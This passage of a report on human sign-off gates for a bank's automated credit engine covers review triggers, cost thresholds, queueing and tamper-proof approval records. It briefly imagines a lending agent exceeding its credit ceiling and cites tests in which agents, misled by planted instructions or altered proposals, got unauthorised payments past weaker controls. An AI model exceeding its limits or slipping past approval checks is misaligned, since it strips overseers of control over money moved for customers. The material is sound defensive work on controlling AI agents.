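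| 4, low | Takes no direct action and sees no customer or financial data | General questions from staff |

The framework counts a person as in the loop only when they review and approve an output before anyone uses it. A bank has an incentive to exaggerate its human review, because a system that needs a person's approval looks less risky than one that acts alone. Northmere could say its engine has "mandatory human review" and point to the five officers. But real-time credit decisions are a Tier 1 example, and a gate covering 2% of them would hardly justify moving the whole engine to Tier 3.

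Human approval would not necessarily lower the tier for the other 2% either, since AI-assisted underwriting is still a Tier 2 example even though a lender makes the final decision. This seems right, because the lender can give a recommendation so much weight that it rarely departs from it, much as in the SCHUFA case. Crowell & Moring advise banks that rely on human review in their risk assessments to make sure the review is more than "a nominal click", and note that records of approvals and interventions can help show this.

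Examiners may treat an agent's activity outside its approved purpose as a control failure even if the result looks reasonable. Suppose a lending agent with a $100,000 ceiling opened a $110,000 line of credit and the customer repaid it in full. The loan would be profitable, but the ceiling would have failed to stop the agent. The bank would have good reason to fix the control before a riskier customer applied.

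The November framework is less certain to cover Northmere's present engine, because the OCC considers it more applicable to generative and agentic AI. Conventional models fall under the model risk guidance that the OCC and the other federal banking agencies revised in April 2026 (SR 26-2 at the Federal Reserve). Northmere's engine is a conventional scoring model, so the April guidance is probably the main reference. The November framework would clearly become relevant if the bank replaced the engine with an agent that collected documents, questioned applicants and opened accounts.

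The OCC and the Federal Reserve now ask about AI in every routine US bank examination, according to Tolomia (2026), which relays a Reuters report based on three people with knowledge of the matter. The regulators ask about lending, customer verification and sanctions screening, among other uses, but have so far not mandated specific practices.

### Why supervisors stop short of a signature on every decision

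Alexander (2026), in *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool*, reports that executives at the Bank of England and the FSB suggested that retaining overall accountability was more important than human review.

Making an executive accountable for the whole engine is a useful addition to a gate but a poor substitute where a single bad decision is expensive and hard to reverse. An executive who answers for all 10,000 of Northmere's daily decisions has to worry about the 9,800 that the officers never see, while a rule about signatures directs attention to the other 200. The executive could also choose among limits, monitoring and gates according to what works. However, accountability mostly takes effect after the money has gone, and it would not have stopped the catering company at 10:40. If the accountable executive runs the lending division, they also have the same interest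 in volume as the people they supervise.

Cost is another reason for restraint. The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, a letter by Wei You Pan of the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70 to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's AI customer-service agent. Tokens, the units of text that AI models process, made up 20 to 25%. Halving the oversight would cut those running costs by more than a third. The figures cover only one kind of agent, and Pan's company sells technology to firms that automate. Still, they suggest why a bank would resist a rule requiring human approval of every automated decision.

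Pan would reserve human judgment for cases such as suspected fraud, rejected loans and large transfers to new counterparties. He says a checkpoint where people rarely intervene may still be worth keeping for audit or accountability, as long as the bank can explain what risk the checkpoint controls.

Pan writes that the Monetary Authority of Singapore similarly urges firms to apply controls in proportion to their risk exposure and their use of AI, and that its framework for AI agents covers how firms can authorise and record an agent's actions and escalate them for human review. In Canada, the banking supervisor's Guideline E-23 on model risk, which takes effect in May 2027, covers model approval. Approving a model is closer to Northmere's power to refuse a new engine than to its power to stop one loan.

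The OCC framework contains a similar kind of approval. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) describes "approval authority at meaningful lifecycle gates", the points in a system's development and use at which someone decides whether it may proceed. A system could pass all of these gates and then make every loan decision without human involvement.

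### Whether the reviewer must belong to the second line

None of these texts requires the person who reviews an individual credit decision to belong to the risk or compliance function. Article 22 of the GDPR gives the customer a right to human intervention "on the part of the controller", which here means the bank as a whole. The AI Act is more explicit, since Article 26 leaves firms free to organise their own resources when they put human oversight into practice. A bank could therefore assign the role to a trained underwriter in its lending division.

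Under Article 26 of the AI Act, a bank can meet its duty to monitor a high-risk system by complying with the internal governance rules in EU financial law. The EBA interprets those rules as requiring independent risk and compliance functions. The second line therefore has a part in monitoring the credit engine, even though the Act gives it no right to sign or block a loan.

The FSB's draft suggests that the staff who monitor a system after deployment should not have taken part in its design and development. This comes close to asking for independence, but from the developers rather than the business line. A lending manager who had never seen the engine's code would qualify, even if her bonus depended on how many loans it approved. The three lines exist largely to deal with that conflict of interest. The FSB's condition about incentives also addresses it, since the manager has less reason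 to stop loans if she earns more when they go through, but a bank could meet the condition by changing her pay instead of moving the job to the risk function.

In the United States, the OCC's framework places human review under "control" and "oversight". It places internal audit and independent challenge under "assurance", which concerns evidence that controls keep working. This suggests that the business may review its own decisions while independent staff test how well it does so. Greenberg Traurig reports that consequential or highly autonomous uses may warrant more frequent or substantive independent challenge, which falls short of giving the challengers sign-off on each case.

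The law therefore lets Northmere choose who signs off, and the better choice depends on which mistake the bank wants to prevent. Second-line officers have an advantage in reviewing large approvals because they earn nothing from the loans. They may be the wrong people to review refusals, however, because they are biased towards refusing. An underwriter in the lending division has more reason to look for evidence in a refused applicant's favour.

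Northmere could therefore send contested refusals to underwriters with the authority to reverse them, and keep its second-line gate for large approvals. Suppose a self-employed electrician contests the refusal of a $60,000 credit line by showing that the engine missed half her income. The underwriter can accept her evidence and propose the credit line, but if the amount meets one of the bank's triggers, a credit officer must still record "no objection" before it opens. The electrician gets a review by someone able to change the result, without bypassing the bank's gate.

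## Choosing which decisions must wait for a person

Under its policy, Northmere holds a credit line only if one of the bank's triggers has sent it for review. All other decisions take effect without an officer seeing them. The OCC's tiers apply to the whole engine, so the bank cannot use them to choose which decisions to hold. Kandikatla and Radeljić rate automated loan approval as high-risk because the model largely determines the result and mistakes are serious, so they recommend that a loan officer or risk manager make the final decision. Northmere has only five officers, so it cannot follow that advice and has to choose which individual decisions to hold.

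### Seven kinds of trigger

Northmere could use several triggers at once and hold any case that meets at least one of them.

| Trigger | Example at Northmere | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value | A first credit line above $50,000 | The largest single losses | Many small bad loans |
| Low confidence | A score close to the cut-off | Close calls | Confident mistakes |
| Irreversibility | The customer can draw the full amount at once | Losses the bank cannot undo | Reversible errors that nobody notices in time |
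| Unusual input | A type of business the engine has never scored | Cases outside the engine's experience | Fraud that looks ordinary |
| Affected customer | An applicant already in financial difficulty | Harm that the bank's own loss figures leave out | Vulnerable customers the bank has not identified |
| Breach of a risk limit | A loan that takes restaurant lending over its ceiling | Risk that builds up across individually sound loans | Risks for which nobody set a limit |
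| Random sample | 50 of the remaining applications | Kinds of error nobody expected | Almost every individual error |

A value trigger is the easiest to write and the easiest to evade. An applicant who wants $90,000 can ask for $45,000 twice, so the trigger should count everything the bank has lent to the customer and any connected companies. It is still worth having, because the number of errors can hide how much money they cost. Deng (2026), in *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?*, tested rules for approving transactions automatically on public datasets. Among European card payments, fraud's share of the money approved was about three times its share of the number of payments approved. Among blockchain transactions, its share by value was only about 4% of its share by count.

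Low confidence and unusual input both suggest that the engine may be wrong, but they must be detected differently. Hendrickx, Perini and colleagues distinguish ambiguity, where similar past cases turned out differently, from novelty, where the model has seen few similar cases (*Machine Learning with a Reject Option*, 2021). Many standard models, including logistic regression and decision trees, learn only to separate one outcome from the other, so they can give a confident score to a business unlike any in their training data. If Northmere's engine works this way, the bank needs a separate filter for unusual applications.

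Another technique, conformal prediction, can flag both problems. It compares a new case with past ones and keeps every outcome that fits well enough at a chosen error rate. For a loan, the result might be "repays", "defaults", both or neither. Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, treat "both" as ambiguity and "neither" as novelty, and accept a prediction only when a single outcome remains. They prove error rates for the accepted predictions, but only by assuming that the order of the cases carries no information. A recession would break that assumption at a bank, probably when the bank most needed the guarantee.

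How reversible an approval is depends on how quickly the money can leave. If Northmere let new customers draw only $5,000 on the first day, a bad $80,000 approval would stay mostly reversible until the next morning, and the officer could review it after the credit line opened. Whether an approval breaches a limit depends on the bank's total lending to similar borrowers. The restaurant's file should therefore show how much the bank has already lent to restaurants, because an officer who reads only about this one may find nothing wrong.

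### When a review is worth its cost

Most of these triggers identify cases where the engine is more likely to be wrong or a mistake would cost more. Northmere can combine the probability and cost of a mistake in one calculation. A decision counts as wrong here if the bank would have reversed it after learning something a reviewer could find, such as bank statements that belong to another company, so a sound loan that later defaults through bad luck does not count.

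The figures below are for a credit line of about $7,000.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Chance that the decision is wrong | Varies by case |
| L | Loss if it is wrong | $4,000 |
| s | Chance that the reviewer blocks a wrong decision | 0.6 |
| f | Chance that the reviewer blocks a sound decision | 0.1 |
| G | Cost of blocking a sound decision | $200 |
| c | Cost of review and delay | $15 |

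Without a review, the bank expects to lose p × L. With one, it pays c, still loses L on the wrong decisions that the reviewer misses, and loses G on the sound decisions that the reviewer blocks. Its expected cost is therefore c + p × (1 − s) × L + (1 − p) × f × G. The review pays when this is less than p × L, which simplifies to:

**p × s × L > c + (1 − p) × f × G**

The left side is the loss that the review prevents, and the right side is what the review costs. Solving for p gives a threshold of (c + fG) ÷ (sL + fG). For Northmere this is $35 ÷ $2,420, or about 1.45%. If an approval has a 3% chance of being wrong, a review prevents $72 of expected loss and costs $34.40. At 1% it prevents $24 and costs $34.80, so the bank loses less on average by approving the loan without review.

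More than half of that cost comes from blocking good customers, and the share grows with the size of the loan. For the $50,000 line discussed earlier, a default would cost $30,000 and wrongly refusing a customer would cost $2,500 in lost income. The threshold is again about 1.45%, because both amounts have grown. A larger loan therefore doesn't automatically justify review at a lower level of doubt. It does deserve priority when officers are short of time, since at a 3% chance of error the net gain from reviewing it is about $282, compared with about $38 for the smaller line.

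The rule would also lead to many mistaken vetoes. At a 3% chance of error, officers would block 11.5% of the files they reviewed, and only about one veto in six would stop a wrong decision. The reviews would still be worth their cost, because a wrong approval costs 20 times as much as a wrong refusal. But the lending division would have reasonable grounds for many of its appeals.

Northmere can also have the engine refuse an application outright, which costs (1 − p) × G. This becomes cheaper than a review when the chance of error is high enough, so review makes sense only in a band between automatic approval and automatic refusal. The band narrows quickly as reviewers get worse:

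| Reviewer blocks this share of wrong decisions (s) | Review beats automatic approval above | Automatic refusal beats review above |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.45% | 9.3% |
| 30% | 2.9% | 5.5% |
| 10% | 8.3% | 4.4% |

In the bottom row, review is never the cheapest choice at any level of doubt. An officer who blocks 10% of both wrong and sound decisions is in effect choosing at random. With Northmere's other figures, the band disappears once s falls below about 18%. The bank can't find s by looking at the engine, so it has to test its officers.

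The calculation leaves out the harm a wrong refusal does to the applicant. A bank that wants to count this harm can add it to G, which raises the point at which automatic refusal begins. The bank must still give refused applicants any human review the law guarantees them.

### The reject option and learning to defer

Computer scientists call a model's ability to decline to decide a case the reject option. C. K. Chow worked out the basic rule in 1957 and developed it in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). The rule is that a model should answer only when its chance of error is below the ratio of the cost of handing the case over to the cost of a mistake. A stricter limit on the chance of error reduces errors among the answers the model gives but leaves more cases for someone else to decide.

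Northmere's rule becomes Chow's if the reviewer is perfect (s = 1 and f = 0). Review is then worth its cost whenever p is above c ÷ L, which is 0.375% here. Real officers make mistakes, so the bank's threshold is almost four times as high. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states Chow's rule with a cost that varies by case, which suits a bank where one file takes five minutes to review and another takes an hour.

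Chow's rule is based on how uncertain the model's prediction is, while "learning to defer" also takes into account whether the person would do better. According to *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025), Madras and colleagues introduced this approach in 2018 by including the human expert's decisions in the loss that the system minimises. Newer methods choose among several experts, so a bank could send restaurant loans to the officer who knows restaurants.

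This can reverse the order in which cases deserve review. Suppose one applicant's bank statements do not match the form, and the approval has a 3% chance of being wrong. An officer who compares the documents would catch 80% of such errors. Another applicant is opening a bakery and has no accounts. That approval has a 6% chance of being wrong, but the officer has little to check and would catch only 10% of the errors. With the other figures unchanged, reviewing the first file gains about $62 and reviewing the second loses about $10. A trigger based only on the engine's uncertainty would send the bakery application to the gate first.

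The reviewer's accuracy can also change during the day. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (2026) models people who improve as they settle into a task and get worse as they tire. Its method considers how much work they have already done before sending them another case. The paper uses simulated reviewers, so it offers a way to plan for fatigue but doesn't measure how fast credit officers tire.

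### How many cases the officers can handle

The cost rule can easily pick out more cases than a bank's staff can review. Northmere's figure of 200 files a day was based on each officer reviewing for eight hours without a break. At a more realistic six hours, the five officers can review 150 files a day.

If the triggers send 4% of the 10,000 daily applications to the gate, reviewers have 400 cases a day. At 12 minutes each, these take 80 hours, so Northmere needs 14 reviewers working six hours a day. With only eight reviewers, it has 48 hours of review time, or 7.2 minutes a case.

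The bank could accept the shorter reviews or send its officers fewer cases. Suppose every case has a 5% chance of being wrong, and hurried officers catch 40% of wrong decisions instead of 60%. Reviewing all 400 quickly, at a cost of $11 each, gains $20,000 a day. Reviewing 240 properly gains $20,640 and lets the other 160 through. This small difference would grow if the cases differed, because the officers could keep the 240 most worth reviewing. Northmere would probably do better to raise its threshold than to rush its officers, but this depends heavily on how much accuracy they lose when rushed.

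A team with enough total hours for its reviews can still build up a long queue, because applications arrive unevenly and an officer who is idle at 9:30 cannot use that time for the rush at 11:00. In the simplest queueing model, with one officer and random arrivals, the average wait before a review starts is u ÷ (1 − u) times the average review time, where u is the share of the officer's time in use. With 12-minute reviews, the wait is 48 minutes when the officer is busy 80% of the time, 108 minutes at 90%, and almost four hours at 95%. At 100%, the queue tends to keep growing.

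Officers who share a queue do better, because whoever is free takes the next file. But Northmere's 14 reviewers would still be busy 95% of the time. If one were away, the others would have 78 hours for 80 hours of work, and ten files would carry over to the next day.

On the card payments, Deng's method sent 46% of transactions to people on average, but in at least 5% of periods it sent all of them. Deng simulated the audits and counted reviews, but did not model shifts or queues. Even so, a bank should plan its staffing for busy days as well as average ones.

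A new referral also causes more delay when the queue is long, because every case behind it waits longer. In *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) include this delay in the referral rule. Their system refers a language model's answer to an expert only when the expected cost of an error exceeds the cost of the review plus that of the extra congestion. If an expert finishes one case per period, clearing ten cases involves 55 case-periods of waiting and clearing 20 involves 210, so doubling the queue almost quadruples the waiting. They tested the method on mathematical and medical questions, assuming that the experts were always right. Accounting for the queue helped when the experts fell behind, but made no difference when they finished each case before the next arrived.

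In this design, the system accepts riskier answers as the queue grows and accepts every answer once the queue is full. That may be fine for a question-answering service, but a clearance gate is meant to stop risky decisions from going through without review. A fraudster could flood the officers with hundreds of doubtful applications, then submit the one they wanted approved. Northmere could let the threshold for mid-sized lines rise from 1.45% to, say, 2% on busy days, but keep the triggers for large first-time lines fixed and make those customers wait.

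### When the engine's confidence is wrong

The rule depends on a reliable value for p. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match what happens, so that about 1% of the decisions it rates as having a 1% chance of error turn out to be wrong. If Northmere's engine reports 1% for a group of applications when the true figure is 3%, all of them go through without review, and the bank gives up a net gain of about $38 on each. If the engine reports 2% when the true figure is 0.5%, the bank loses about $23 on each review and takes reviewers' time from cases where it would be more useful.

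*Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold a case falls, so a calibration error matters only if it puts a case on the wrong side. Northmere still makes the right decision if its engine reports 0.2% when the truth is 0.6%, because both figures are on the same side of its threshold. If the bank instead reviews the 400 most doubtful cases each day, the engine only has to rank cases correctly, but the bank can't work out from a ranking alone whether 400 is too many or too few.

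Errors near the threshold are more serious. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (Fumera, Roli and Giacinto, 2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the probabilities contain errors. The paper proposes a separate threshold for each class of outcome, and reports that this worked better on remote-sensing images. Northmere could similarly set different thresholds for established customers and new businesses if it found that the engine was overconfident about only one group.

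A bank also gets feedback on only some of its decisions. In Saketos and colleagues' setting, the system gets no feedback on whether the answers it accepted were right. It can therefore overestimate its accuracy on a type of case, stop referring those cases to experts, and never receive the feedback that would correct the estimate. Their method assumes the lowest plausible accuracy until experts have reviewed enough cases. Lending has the opposite gap, since a bank sees over months how approved loans perform but never learns how blocked loans would have performed. *PixSim* (2026), a simulator of instant-payment fraud, records whether each payment was fraudulent, including the blocked ones, which a real bank cannot do.

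The random sample is most useful here. If Northmere reviewed 50 of the remaining 9,600 applications each day, it would have 3,000 results after 60 working days. With a true error rate of 1%, the sample would contain about 30 wrong decisions, and officers with s at 0.6 would find 18 of them. They would also flag about 297 sound decisions, so the bank would need a second, more careful check before treating the flags as errors. Officers could do these reviews after the credit line opened, because the reviews are meant to measure the engine.

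Random checks are done by the same officers who review decisions at the gate. In Deng's test on e-commerce payments, with outcomes arriving three days late, checking 10% of transactions at random kept the total share needing human review to 23.2%. That share rose to 27.0% when only 5% were checked, because the bank had too little evidence to automate more decisions, and to 37.6% when 30% were checked, because the checks themselves took so much time.

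### Who should own the thresholds

If the lending division could edit the triggers, it could keep loans from reaching the gate without ever appealing against a veto. Raising the value trigger from $50,000 to $80,000 would let many large loans through without human review. The inputs to the cost rule need protection too. If the division claimed that each wrongly refused customer costs $1,000 instead of $200, the threshold would rise from 1.45% to 4.6%. The risk function could lower the threshold to about 0.6% by setting that cost at zero.

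Deng has risk owners set the acceptable error rates and the required statistical confidence, while operations staff supply the score bands, audit rate, delays and workload limits. Risk owners also decide how much the error rate may have changed since the last audited cases. The bank's records so far cannot settle this, because they are consistent with today's decisions all turning out well or all turning out badly.

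That choice can affect how many decisions are automated more than the model does. On the e-commerce payments, Deng's method automated 84.4% of decisions if risk owners assumed the error rate would not change, but only 5.4% if they assumed it could rise each day by 2.5% of the permitted maximum. Deng therefore wants the assumption fixed before anyone looks at the audit errors. Otherwise, whoever wants more automation can pick the assumption that allows it.

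At Northmere, the chief risk officer should be responsible for the triggers. The finance department should estimate the losses and the lost income, because it has less to gain from a high or low estimate. The lending division should supply data and be free to argue for a change. The chief risk officer could tighten a trigger immediately, but should need approval from the board's risk committee to loosen one, including through any rule for busy days. Requiring approval also guards against the chief risk officer raising the threshold because the team is overworked.

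The owner should recheck the thresholds whenever the engine changes, even if nobody has edited them. *Governing Agentic AI in FinTech* (Han, 2026) reports an experiment on credit data from the scoring company FICO, in which a routine model update moved one applicant's score by just 0.0092, enough to cross the lender's cut-off. A similar shift at Northmere could send a doubtful application past the gate without the lending division needing anyone's permission.

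## How a decision is held, reviewed and released, step by step

When a trigger sends an application to Northmere's gate, the engine's approval becomes a proposal that nobody can carry out yet. This hold changes what happens to the catering company's application.

### One application from proposal to release

On Monday at 10:00 the engine approves the caterer's application for $80,000. The owner has stated sales of $34,000 a month, and Northmere lends up to 20% of annual sales, or $81,600 in this case. The software saves the proposal as version 1 and locks its terms. The value trigger then puts the proposal on hold because it is for a first credit line above $50,000.

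The software then assigns the file to a credit officer, who opens it at 11:30. The bank statements belong to another company and show sales of only $14,600 a month. At 11:42 the officer vetoes the proposal and records why.

A lender phones the owner and learns that she runs two companies from the same kitchen. She had added their sales together and uploaded the wrong company's statements. The catering company alone takes in $19,400 a month, which supports a line of up to $46,560. On Tuesday the lender submits version 2, for $45,000, with the right statements. On Wednesday the officer records "no objection", and the account system opens the line.

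Version 2 shows a gap in Northmere's triggers. It falls below $50,000, so the engine could have opened the line without review. A lender could escape many vetoes by reducing the amount. Northmere should send every resubmission after a veto back to the gate, whatever its size. The same officer should review it if possible, so a lender cannot keep resubmitting until a more lenient officer gets the file.

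| State | What enters | What leaves | Who or what acts next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposed | The application and the engine's result | A numbered version with fixed terms | The triggers |
| Held | The version and the trigger it met | A place in the queue and a notice to the customer | The assignment software |
| Assigned | The queue entry, the rota and declared conflicts | A named officer and a deadline | The officer |
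| Reviewed | The form, statements, existing debts and engine's result | The officer's findings | The officer |
| Cleared | Findings without an objection | A "no objection" for this version, with an expiry time | The account system |
| Blocked | Findings with an objection | A veto with reasons | The lender, who can resubmit or appeal |
| Amended | New terms or evidence | A new version, which goes on hold; the old one is dead | The triggers |
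| Escalated | The veto and the lender's appeal | A written ruling | The chief executive |
| Released | The clearance and the version it covers | An open credit line | Nobody |
| Expired | A version past its deadline | A closed file and a notice to the customer | The lender, with a new proposal |

A hold on one application does not have to stop other work. *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) describes a design in which the software saves the whole request and suspends it, while the AI agent that made the request carries on with other tasks or tells the customer about the wait. If the approver accepts the request, the software resumes from the saved copy, so the terms cannot change during the wait. If the approver rejects it, the agent receives the approver's reasons.

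### What makes the hold real

Marking an application "pending" does not hold it if the engine can still open the account. Bindschaedler, Kossmann and colleagues (2026) explain in *Guarded Commits* why this problem has grown with AI agents. The person who approved a code change used to hold the login that carried it out. Now an agent may hold that login while the person reviews the change elsewhere, so the agent can proceed without approval. In the paper's design, only a separate component holds the login, and it checks the stored approval before it acts.

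At Northmere, the engine should be able to send proposals to the account system but have no permission to open a credit line. The bank can test this by trying to open a dummy account with the engine's login. It should also try the lenders' logins and the overnight batch jobs, because a credit line could bypass the gate through any route the bank forgot to block.

The proposer must also not be able to approve the proposal, a rule known as separation of duties. The software can enforce this by accepting clearances only from people on the list of credit officers, and never from the person who submitted the version. But the rule does not control what happens after approval. For example, an officer could properly clear a $45,000 credit line, and a faulty program could then open one for $54,000.

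To prevent this, the approval has to cover one exact version. The software can calculate a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the proposal, and store it with the officer's clearance. The account system calculates the hash again before opening the line and stops if the two hashes differ. Where reviewers may edit a proposal, Bindschaedler's team store separate hashes for the original, the edit and the result. Northmere's officers are not allowed to edit proposals, so any change comes from the lender and starts a new version.

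A proposal can also become unsafe while its terms stay the same. *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an invoice that a firm approves for payment shortly before it blocks the supplier. The paper's system ties the approval to the facts at the time, so the approval lapses when the supplier's status changes. Northmere's account system should likewise recheck the sanctions lists, the customer's debts and the ceiling on catering loans. A $12 card purchase should not cancel a clearance, or the officers would review the same files repeatedly. The lending policy should list the changes that do cancel one.

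The clearance for version 2 expires on Friday at 17:00, because bank statements go out of date, and it works only once. Without the single-use rule, the account system might open the line, lose the confirmation message, try again and open a second one. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, an approval counts as used from the moment execution begins, even if the computer then crashes. This prevents duplicates, but after a crash somebody has to check whether the line opened before anyone issues a new approval.

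The same system compares what changed with what the firm approved. If a forgotten promotional rule raised every new credit line by 10%, the system would catch that an approved $45,000 line had become $49,500. In tests on 206 public business tasks, it let every correct execution through and stopped every incorrect one that the researchers tried. The tasks did not include a bank's lending systems, where it may be harder to observe every change.

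Reusing an old approval for a similar case would save officers' time, but it weakens the link to one version. Bindschaedler and colleagues replayed 271,035 records of people reviewing computer code, translations and writing suggestions. They allowed reuse only when the software's standardised descriptions of two cases matched exactly, which avoided just 0.9% of code reviews. For translations, they also tried a rule that skipped review of short, apparently low-risk passages. In about 63% of the additional cases it skipped, the result differed from the human reviewer's decision. These differences do not prove that the rule was wrong, but a bank should test a similar rule before letting it clear loans.

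### Testing the separation of deciding from acting

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) gives the fullest financial version of this design. An AI agent can only submit a structured proposal that states the action, amount, recipient and other terms. A separate program with fixed rules checks the proposal against the agent's mandate, the current policy, the limits and any human approval required. If the proposal passes, the program issues a digital token that covers that exact proposal, expires soon and works only once. The system that moves the money then verifies the token itself.

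If the program cannot confirm something important, such as the policy in force, it rejects the proposal or sends it to an eligible, independent person. The agent's own explanation goes into the file but is not grounds for approval. For example, an agent cannot pay the caterer $80,000 without the required signature, however persuasive its explanation.

Gong and colleagues ran 48 scripted scenarios across corporate treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Of these, 36 included an attempt to get an unauthorised action through, for example by changing the recipient after the check.

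| Arrangement | Unauthorised actions accepted | Valid actions accepted |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can execute directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Checks run in the software that directs the agent | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| A separate program issues a single-use token | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The middle arrangement caught excessive amounts and missing approvals. It failed when the policy was out of date, when planted instructions misled the agent, when somebody changed the proposal after the check, or when somebody reused an old approval. Twelve of its 20 failures were late changes or reused approvals, which version binding and single use address. In the other four scenarios, the payment went through but the service never arrived, and only the separate program kept the case open.

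These results show that the mechanism works as designed, but they give little evidence of how it would perform in a bank. The researchers wrote both the controls and the attacks, and they expected all-or-nothing results because each protection was either compulsory or absent. They used no live AI model and did not test stolen keys, collusion, a compromised control program or the manual route for outages. Eight valid cases are far too few to estimate how often the design would delay a good loan.

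The test also left out the quality of the human review. If the officer had cleared version 1 without reading the statements, the program would have found a valid signature on the right version and released $80,000.

### When nobody answers

A hold needs a rule for what happens when the deadline passes before a reviewer has decided. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) lets each organisation choose between ending the request and keeping it on hold. A bank might also let the automated decision go ahead or pass it to a more senior person. It can choose by comparing the expected loss from releasing the decision unread with the expected harm from making a legitimate customer wait.

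| Case | Expected loss if released unread | Expected harm from waiting | Default |
|---|---|---|---|
| First credit line of $80,000 | 3% × $48,000 = $1,440 | 97% × $40 = $39 | Stays blocked |
| Overdraft extension of $300, the day before rent is due | 2% × $300 = $6 | 98% × $50 late fee = $49 | Goes ahead after two hours |
| Payroll of $400,000, stopped by fraud software on Friday afternoon | 3% × $400,000 = $12,000 | 97% × 150 staff × $100 = $14,550 | Passes to the duty manager |

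The credit line should stay blocked because a day's delay does little harm. Applications still need a final deadline, so Northmere closes any that have waited ten working days and tells the customer. The bank should record these as expired rather than refused, because otherwise a shortage of officers would look like strict lending.

Delay is the greater danger for the overdraft, since the customer could miss the rent over a sum that the bank can afford to lose. Northmere should still cap the total it releases by default each day, because anyone who learned about the two-hour limit could otherwise submit hundreds of requests and wait. A payment with a possible sanctions match should never go ahead by default, however small it is.

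Wrongly releasing the payroll and wrongly blocking it would both be expensive, and the estimates are too close to decide between them, which is enough to justify half an hour of a senior person's time. Suppose the duty manager compares the payroll with last month's and finds that 146 of the 150 bank accounts are unchanged. The manager can ask the customer to resubmit those 146 payments as a new version, release them, and hold the other four until somebody has phoned the employees. If the duty manager does not answer either, the request passes to a named deputy, and if the deputy does not answer, it stays blocked. Without this final default, escalation would only pass the undecided request to someone more senior.

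### What the sign-off record contains

The sign-off record stores who cleared or blocked a decision, on what evidence, when and why. As Bindschaedler and colleagues point out, a log entry such as "Alice approved" does not show what she approved or which policy applied. At Northmere, the same entry could refer to either version of the caterer's application.

GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, a submission on the FSB's draft, gives a useful list of what a person's decision needs to count as the institution's own. The system must confirm the reviewer's identity, and the reviewer needs delegated authority, the relevant evidence, a process to follow and a record that others can review. The company's founder has applied for a patent on this kind of system and offers no comparison with other approaches. Even so, a bank could meet all these requirements with ordinary workflow software.

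The complete record below covers the officer's clearance of version 2. The last column shows what many systems would accept instead.

| Field | Complete record | Empty record |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | Credit line 20817, version 2, $45,000 at 11.5%; hash stored | Credit line 20817 |
| Proposed by | J. Marsh, retail lending; engine 4.2 estimates a 2.1% chance of default | System |
| Reason for the hold | Resubmission after the veto of version 1 | Manual review |
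| Evidence | Saved copies of the form, the May to October statements, the company register entry and a note of the call with the owner | None |
| Policy | Small-business lending policy, version 14 | None |
| Reviewer | R. Haddad, credit officer, under the written delegation of 3 August; no conflict declared | Risk team |
| Time | Opened 11 November 2026, 10:05; decided 10:19 | 11 November 2026 |
| Outcome | No objection | Approved |
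| Reason | Statements carry the applicant's name and registration number. Sales average $19,400 a month, so the policy maximum is $46,560. The owner's other company has no debt to Northmere. | Reviewed, OK |
| Validity | One use, until 13 November, 17:00 | None |
| Result | Account system opened $45,000 at 10:20 | None |

A later reviewer can check each part of Haddad's reason, including the statements' $19,400 monthly average and the calculation that 20% of a year's sales at that rate is $46,560. If the loan goes bad, the bank can see whether Haddad misread the statements, the policy was too generous or the customer was unlucky. The bank could not disprove a note that said only "Reviewed, OK", and would learn little from it.

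The record should hold copies of the documents rather than links, because a linked file may change. It should also include a note of anything the officer learned elsewhere. The phone call explains why the owner sent another company's statements, and without a note of it, a later reader might wonder why Northmere lent to her.

The engine's version number is included because an updated engine may not reproduce the old decision. The model update in Han's credit experiment added data but did not change the code or cut-offs. It barely affected how well the model separated good borrowers from bad ones overall, yet it changed 23 of 1,937 decisions. Only the saved copy of the old model could reproduce a refusal that the update had turned into a referral to a person, so Northmere needs to keep each retired engine as well as its scores.

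Keeping the old system is harder when another company runs it. Han gave 32 invented financial cases to four successive releases of a commercial language model. All the decisions matched the original ones through the second release, but only 29 of the 32 matched after that. The newest release also rejected a setting that reduces random variation in the answers. Han therefore wants firms to renew an agent's authority whenever there is a material change in its model, how it is put together or the evidence they keep. A fixed annual review could miss such a change. The principle covers agents that "act with approval", the level of autonomy at which Northmere's gate operates. If the bank updates its engine while applications are on hold, it should rescore them and create a new version of any whose result changes.

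A reproducible decision can still be a bad one. In another of Han's tests, a small language model gave the same output every time because it approved all 32 real credit applications, including 12 that the older credit model had refused. When Han linked 50 agents in a chain, two different small models each gave 30 of the 32 applicants the same answer. Even with a complete record, an officer would learn almost nothing from such recommendations.

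Apart from the credit model, Han's tests used small sets of cases, and most of the experiments with chains of agents used small models. Han did not measure how well the systems explained their decisions. The tests also did not include human approvers, so later research would need to test whether people keep signing off at the same rate as an agent's explanations become less reliable.

### Two signatures, and release in an emergency

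The FSB's final guidance calls more intensive human oversight critical in higher-risk uses, according to CNA. One way to provide it is dual authorisation, in which either of two officers can block the version under review. If each officer independently stops 60% of wrong decisions, 16% get past both. But if the second officer simply follows the first, 40% get through, even though the bank has paid for two reviews. Northmere should therefore hide the first officer's conclusion until the second has recorded their own.

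A second officer also blocks more good customers. If each officer wrongly blocks 10% of sound decisions, the two together block 19%. For the $50,000 credit line discussed earlier, a wrong approval costs $30,000 and a wrong refusal $2,500. At a 3% chance of error, the second review is not worthwhile, because it prevents another $216 of expected loss but costs about $233. It becomes worthwhile at 5%, where it prevents $360 and costs about $229.

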